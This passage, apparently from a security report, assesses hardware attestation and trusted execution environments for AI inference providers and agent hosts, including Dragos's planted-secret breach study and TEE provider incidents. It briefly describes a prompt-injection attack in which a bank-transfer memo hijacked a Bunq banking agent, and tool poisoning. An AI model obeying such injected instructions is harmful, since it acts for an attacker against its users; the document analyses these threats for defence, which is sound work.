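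These systems show that attestation can work for very large numbers of people. They are weaker evidence about agent hosts, because they mainly run a model on a user's text, for example to summarize unread messages, while the invoice agent also holds a credential and uses it for weeks.

The AI laboratories have published more than they have shipped. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that would reach the last step:

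1. A small program called the loader runs in its own virtual machine. It is the only part of the model server that sees unencrypted prompts or model weights.
2. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs nothing that several engineers have not reviewed.
3. A TPM measures how the loader's machine booted.
4. A key server checks the measurement and releases the decryption keys only if it passes.

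The hypervisor isolates the loader, so for now Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. The design would therefore restrict Anthropic's staff and intruders in its servers more than it would restrict the cloud operator. Anthropic calls the design early work and does not promise a product.

Anthropic announced a scheme called EFS in September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report, EFS stores a business's data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys, and sends alerts from automated monitoring straight to the customer. Customers control their stored data, but the report mentions no protection for data while the model is processing it, so EFS does not fit on the scale.

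OpenAI is closer to offering a product. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that on 25 November 2026 the company began testing a service that processes prompts in attested hardware environments with a small group of business customers. 凤凰网 adds that the service is at the alpha stage and has no published price. The company with the invoice agent cannot buy it yet. OpenAI's machines will presumably produce attestations for the test customers. How far up the scale the service gets will depend on whether the customers' software checks those attestations and refuses to send a prompt if the check fails.

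### Agent platforms and agent identities

For agents, the developments of autumn 2026 were mostly new tools rather than new users. On 19 October, Fortanix added support for Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside TEEs on Kubernetes. Blake says the platform releases keys only after attestation succeeds. A customer could therefore reach the last step of the scale without changing its application, but Blake names no customer that has done so with agents.

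KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines inside Kubernetes, is at an earlier stage. Anthony (2026), in *Confidential computing and AI agents push KubeVirt VMs forward*, reports that its maintainers want it to become one of the isolation options for Kubernetes' agent sandbox project and are also working towards confidential computing. A sandbox alone would not keep out the machine's operator.

Products that give agents identities mostly manage without hardware. *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* lists several:

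| Product or protocol | What identifies or authorises the agent | Hardware attestation required? |
|---|---|---|
| Okta for AI Agents | Standard login and access tokens | No |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | A signed identity in each request | No |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Tokens tied to what the user authorised | No |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Signed instructions from the user | No |

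The speaker was urging the industry to add hardware attestation, so he or she had a reason to stress its absence, but would also be unlikely to leave out a well-known customer. Vendors may have changed their products since the talk in June. A company can also do more than a protocol requires. For example, it could keep the key that signs its Visa requests in a TPM, although the merchant would have no way to tell.

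The slides describe one large deployment, at Uber, which gives each agent an identity through SPIRE and issues a new token each time one agent hands work to another. Uber doesn't run SPIRE in a TEE, so the tokens show who delegated the task but provide no hardware evidence about the server that issued them.

### What Dragos found at inference providers

The best recent argument for adoption comes from an experiment by Dragos, an industrial security company. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), the company reports that three AI providers were hacked, prompts were stolen, and zero-data-retention settings, which are supposed to stop a provider from keeping requests, were ignored.

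*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each contained a unique web link and a working credential, such as a key to an empty Amazon cloud account, so anyone who used either must have read that prompt. The test exposed breaches at three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys within hours.

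Other leaks happened without a break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes a kind of marketplace where the cheapest seller takes each request and sellers could read and keep customers' prompts by turning on their logs. The Chinese developer MiniMax acknowledged that its security system had saved links from prompts and opened some of them, including links from requests marked for zero retention.

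OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. Some of these withdrawals were only precautionary. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, cites another contract failure. The office software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contract to keep none.

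Attested processing would have helped in some of these cases more than in others:

| Leak | Would attested processing have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Attackers inside a hosting company copied prompts | Probably, if the customer encrypted each prompt to a machine it had checked, and the software on that machine was sound |
| Marketplace sellers read prompts in their logs | Yes, if the prompt stayed encrypted on its way through the seller |
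| A provider's own security system saved and opened links | Only if that system was outside the protected machine, or reviewers found it in the measured code and objected |
| A supplier kept data despite its contract | Only if reviewers confirmed that the measured code could not keep data |

The findings also support the simpler precaution of keeping credentials out of the prompt. If an invoice agent had kept its mailbox token out of the prompt, none of these leaks would have exposed the token, with or without a TEE, though they could still have exposed the invoices.

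### Breaches at providers that use TEEs

One of the providers that OpenRouter dropped was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based services. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and that the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. The hardware worked as designed, but Phala had not used it properly on that server. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent none after 11 November.

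NEAR AI, another such provider, failed differently. Miller traces the failure to SGLang, the open-source program that served the company's models inside the TEE. SGLang's function for updating model weights can also run code, and NEAR AI had set no password for it. A bug in the company's proxy let an outside request through. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. A correct measurement would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in the approved software.

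The attacker also reached 18 agents on an older system and took their chat histories, settings and logs. Those agents were not running in a TEE, although NEAR AI sells that protection, so they rank no higher than the bottom of the scale. The case is small, but it is rare public evidence about real agent hosts.

The app maker teemoon, which reviews NEAR AI's published software images, had come close to finding the flaw. It noted the missing password in August and, in September, that only the proxy blocked access, but it missed both the proxy bug and the way to run code. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, and of no provider with a bug bounty that covers it.

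Customers' checks can also be incomplete. Kang's team examined six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, verification passed even though the customer had not approved the model, or there was no evidence that the processor and the GPU had worked on the same request. Kang proposes mathematical proofs that the software cannot leak or keep data. One of the first such proofs covers a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than those most agents use.

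### Regulation and standards

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to protect data "at rest, in use or in transit". That wording does not specify a method, so a bank could argue that strict access controls are enough. IDC reports that 77% of respondents were more likely to consider confidential computing because of DORA, but 52.1% were only "a little" more likely. Most of the 600 respondents are probably not bound by the law, since only 100 work in financial services and only 165 are in France or Germany, the two EU countries in the survey. Just 22% ranked DORA compliance as a top priority.

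Regulators have accepted the technology more readily than they have required it. According to *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck*, Sweden's data protection authority decided in May 2026 that TEEs satisfy the security requirement in Article 32 of the EU's data protection law. A company can therefore cite its use of a TEE if an auditor asks how it protects personal data, but it isn't obliged to use one. In the same month, the US National Security Agency published guidance on the Model Context Protocol that called for cryptographic agent identities and reliable logs, but not for hardware to back them. As of June, none of the proposed changes to the protocol included attestation.

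NIST's work on agents could change this. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, has asked for a government standard for AI services whose providers are technically unable to see user data. It also wants agents that can make financial transactions to keep their keys in certified hardware modules or TEEs, a rule that would apply to the invoice agent once it could pay bills. Neither proposal is NIST policy so far.

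The consortium overstates its case when it tells NIST that running tool servers in attested TEEs prevents tool poisoning, in which a tool carries malicious instructions. Attestation can expose a tool that someone altered after approval, but not one that was already malicious when the company approved it.

### The case for doing without

Opponents can accept everything above about inference providers and still argue that a team should spend its time elsewhere, because an attacker can send an agent a malicious email from anywhere but must control the host to read its memory. *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* itself cites a €0.01 bank transfer whose memo contained instructions that hijacked a banking agent at Bunq. One of its slides says this attack is impossible in a TEE because the channel is attested and sealed, but an appendix correctly says that attestation does not stop prompt injection.

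A sandbox and narrow permissions defend against that attack directly. A read-only mailbox token and a short list of permitted addresses take much less work to set up than a verifier. They also protect the company no matter who owns the server, so a team that has neither should set them up first.

Contracts cover part of the remaining risk. A large cloud provider has auditors, a reputation and enough money to pay damages, and some providers are starting to log their own staff's access. Blake describes new Microsoft tools for sovereign clouds that include an unalterable log of who accessed a production system. None of the incidents above involved a large cloud provider's staff reading a customer's memory. The weakness of contracts, as the Notion case shows, is that the customer learns of a breach afterwards, if at all. But the case also shows that a supplier can be held to account, which is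 harder with an anonymous marketplace seller.

A team can also remove the operator by running the model itself. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists costs $6,950, but its researchers think that for most teams, self-hosting suits only the most sensitive work.

A prompt injection sent by email usually compromises one company's agent, while an intruder in a hosting company can read the requests of every customer on the machines they reach. Prompt injection can be the more likely attack on any one team even if a breach at the hosting company does more damage overall. Defences against the two attacks compete only for the same engineers' time.

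| Team | Stronger case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company that runs models or agents for many customers | Adopt | One break-in exposes all of them, and they can't inspect its servers |
| Hospitals or banks that combine their records | Adopt | No participant, and no host, may see the others' data |
| A developer that installs a private model on customers' machines | Adopt | The owner of the machine is the likeliest thief |
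| A small company with one internal agent at a major cloud provider | Do without at first | Prompt injection and overly broad tokens are likelier problems |
| Programmers who run coding agents on their own laptops | Do without | They are the operator, and they need protection from the agent |
| A team with nobody to maintain reference values | Do without, or buy a hosted service | It would probably switch the check off after the first false alarm |

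The company with the invoice agent is in the fourth row. If it sends invoices to an outside model, it should look first at that model's provider, because the agent's confidential VM does not protect invoices once they reach the provider. It could call the model's developer directly instead of going through a reseller, and replace account numbers with placeholders. If its cloud provider offers confidential VMs at little extra cost, it can switch one on now and add the broker's check once someone has time to maintain it. Until that check is in place, the company should not count the token as protected from the operator.
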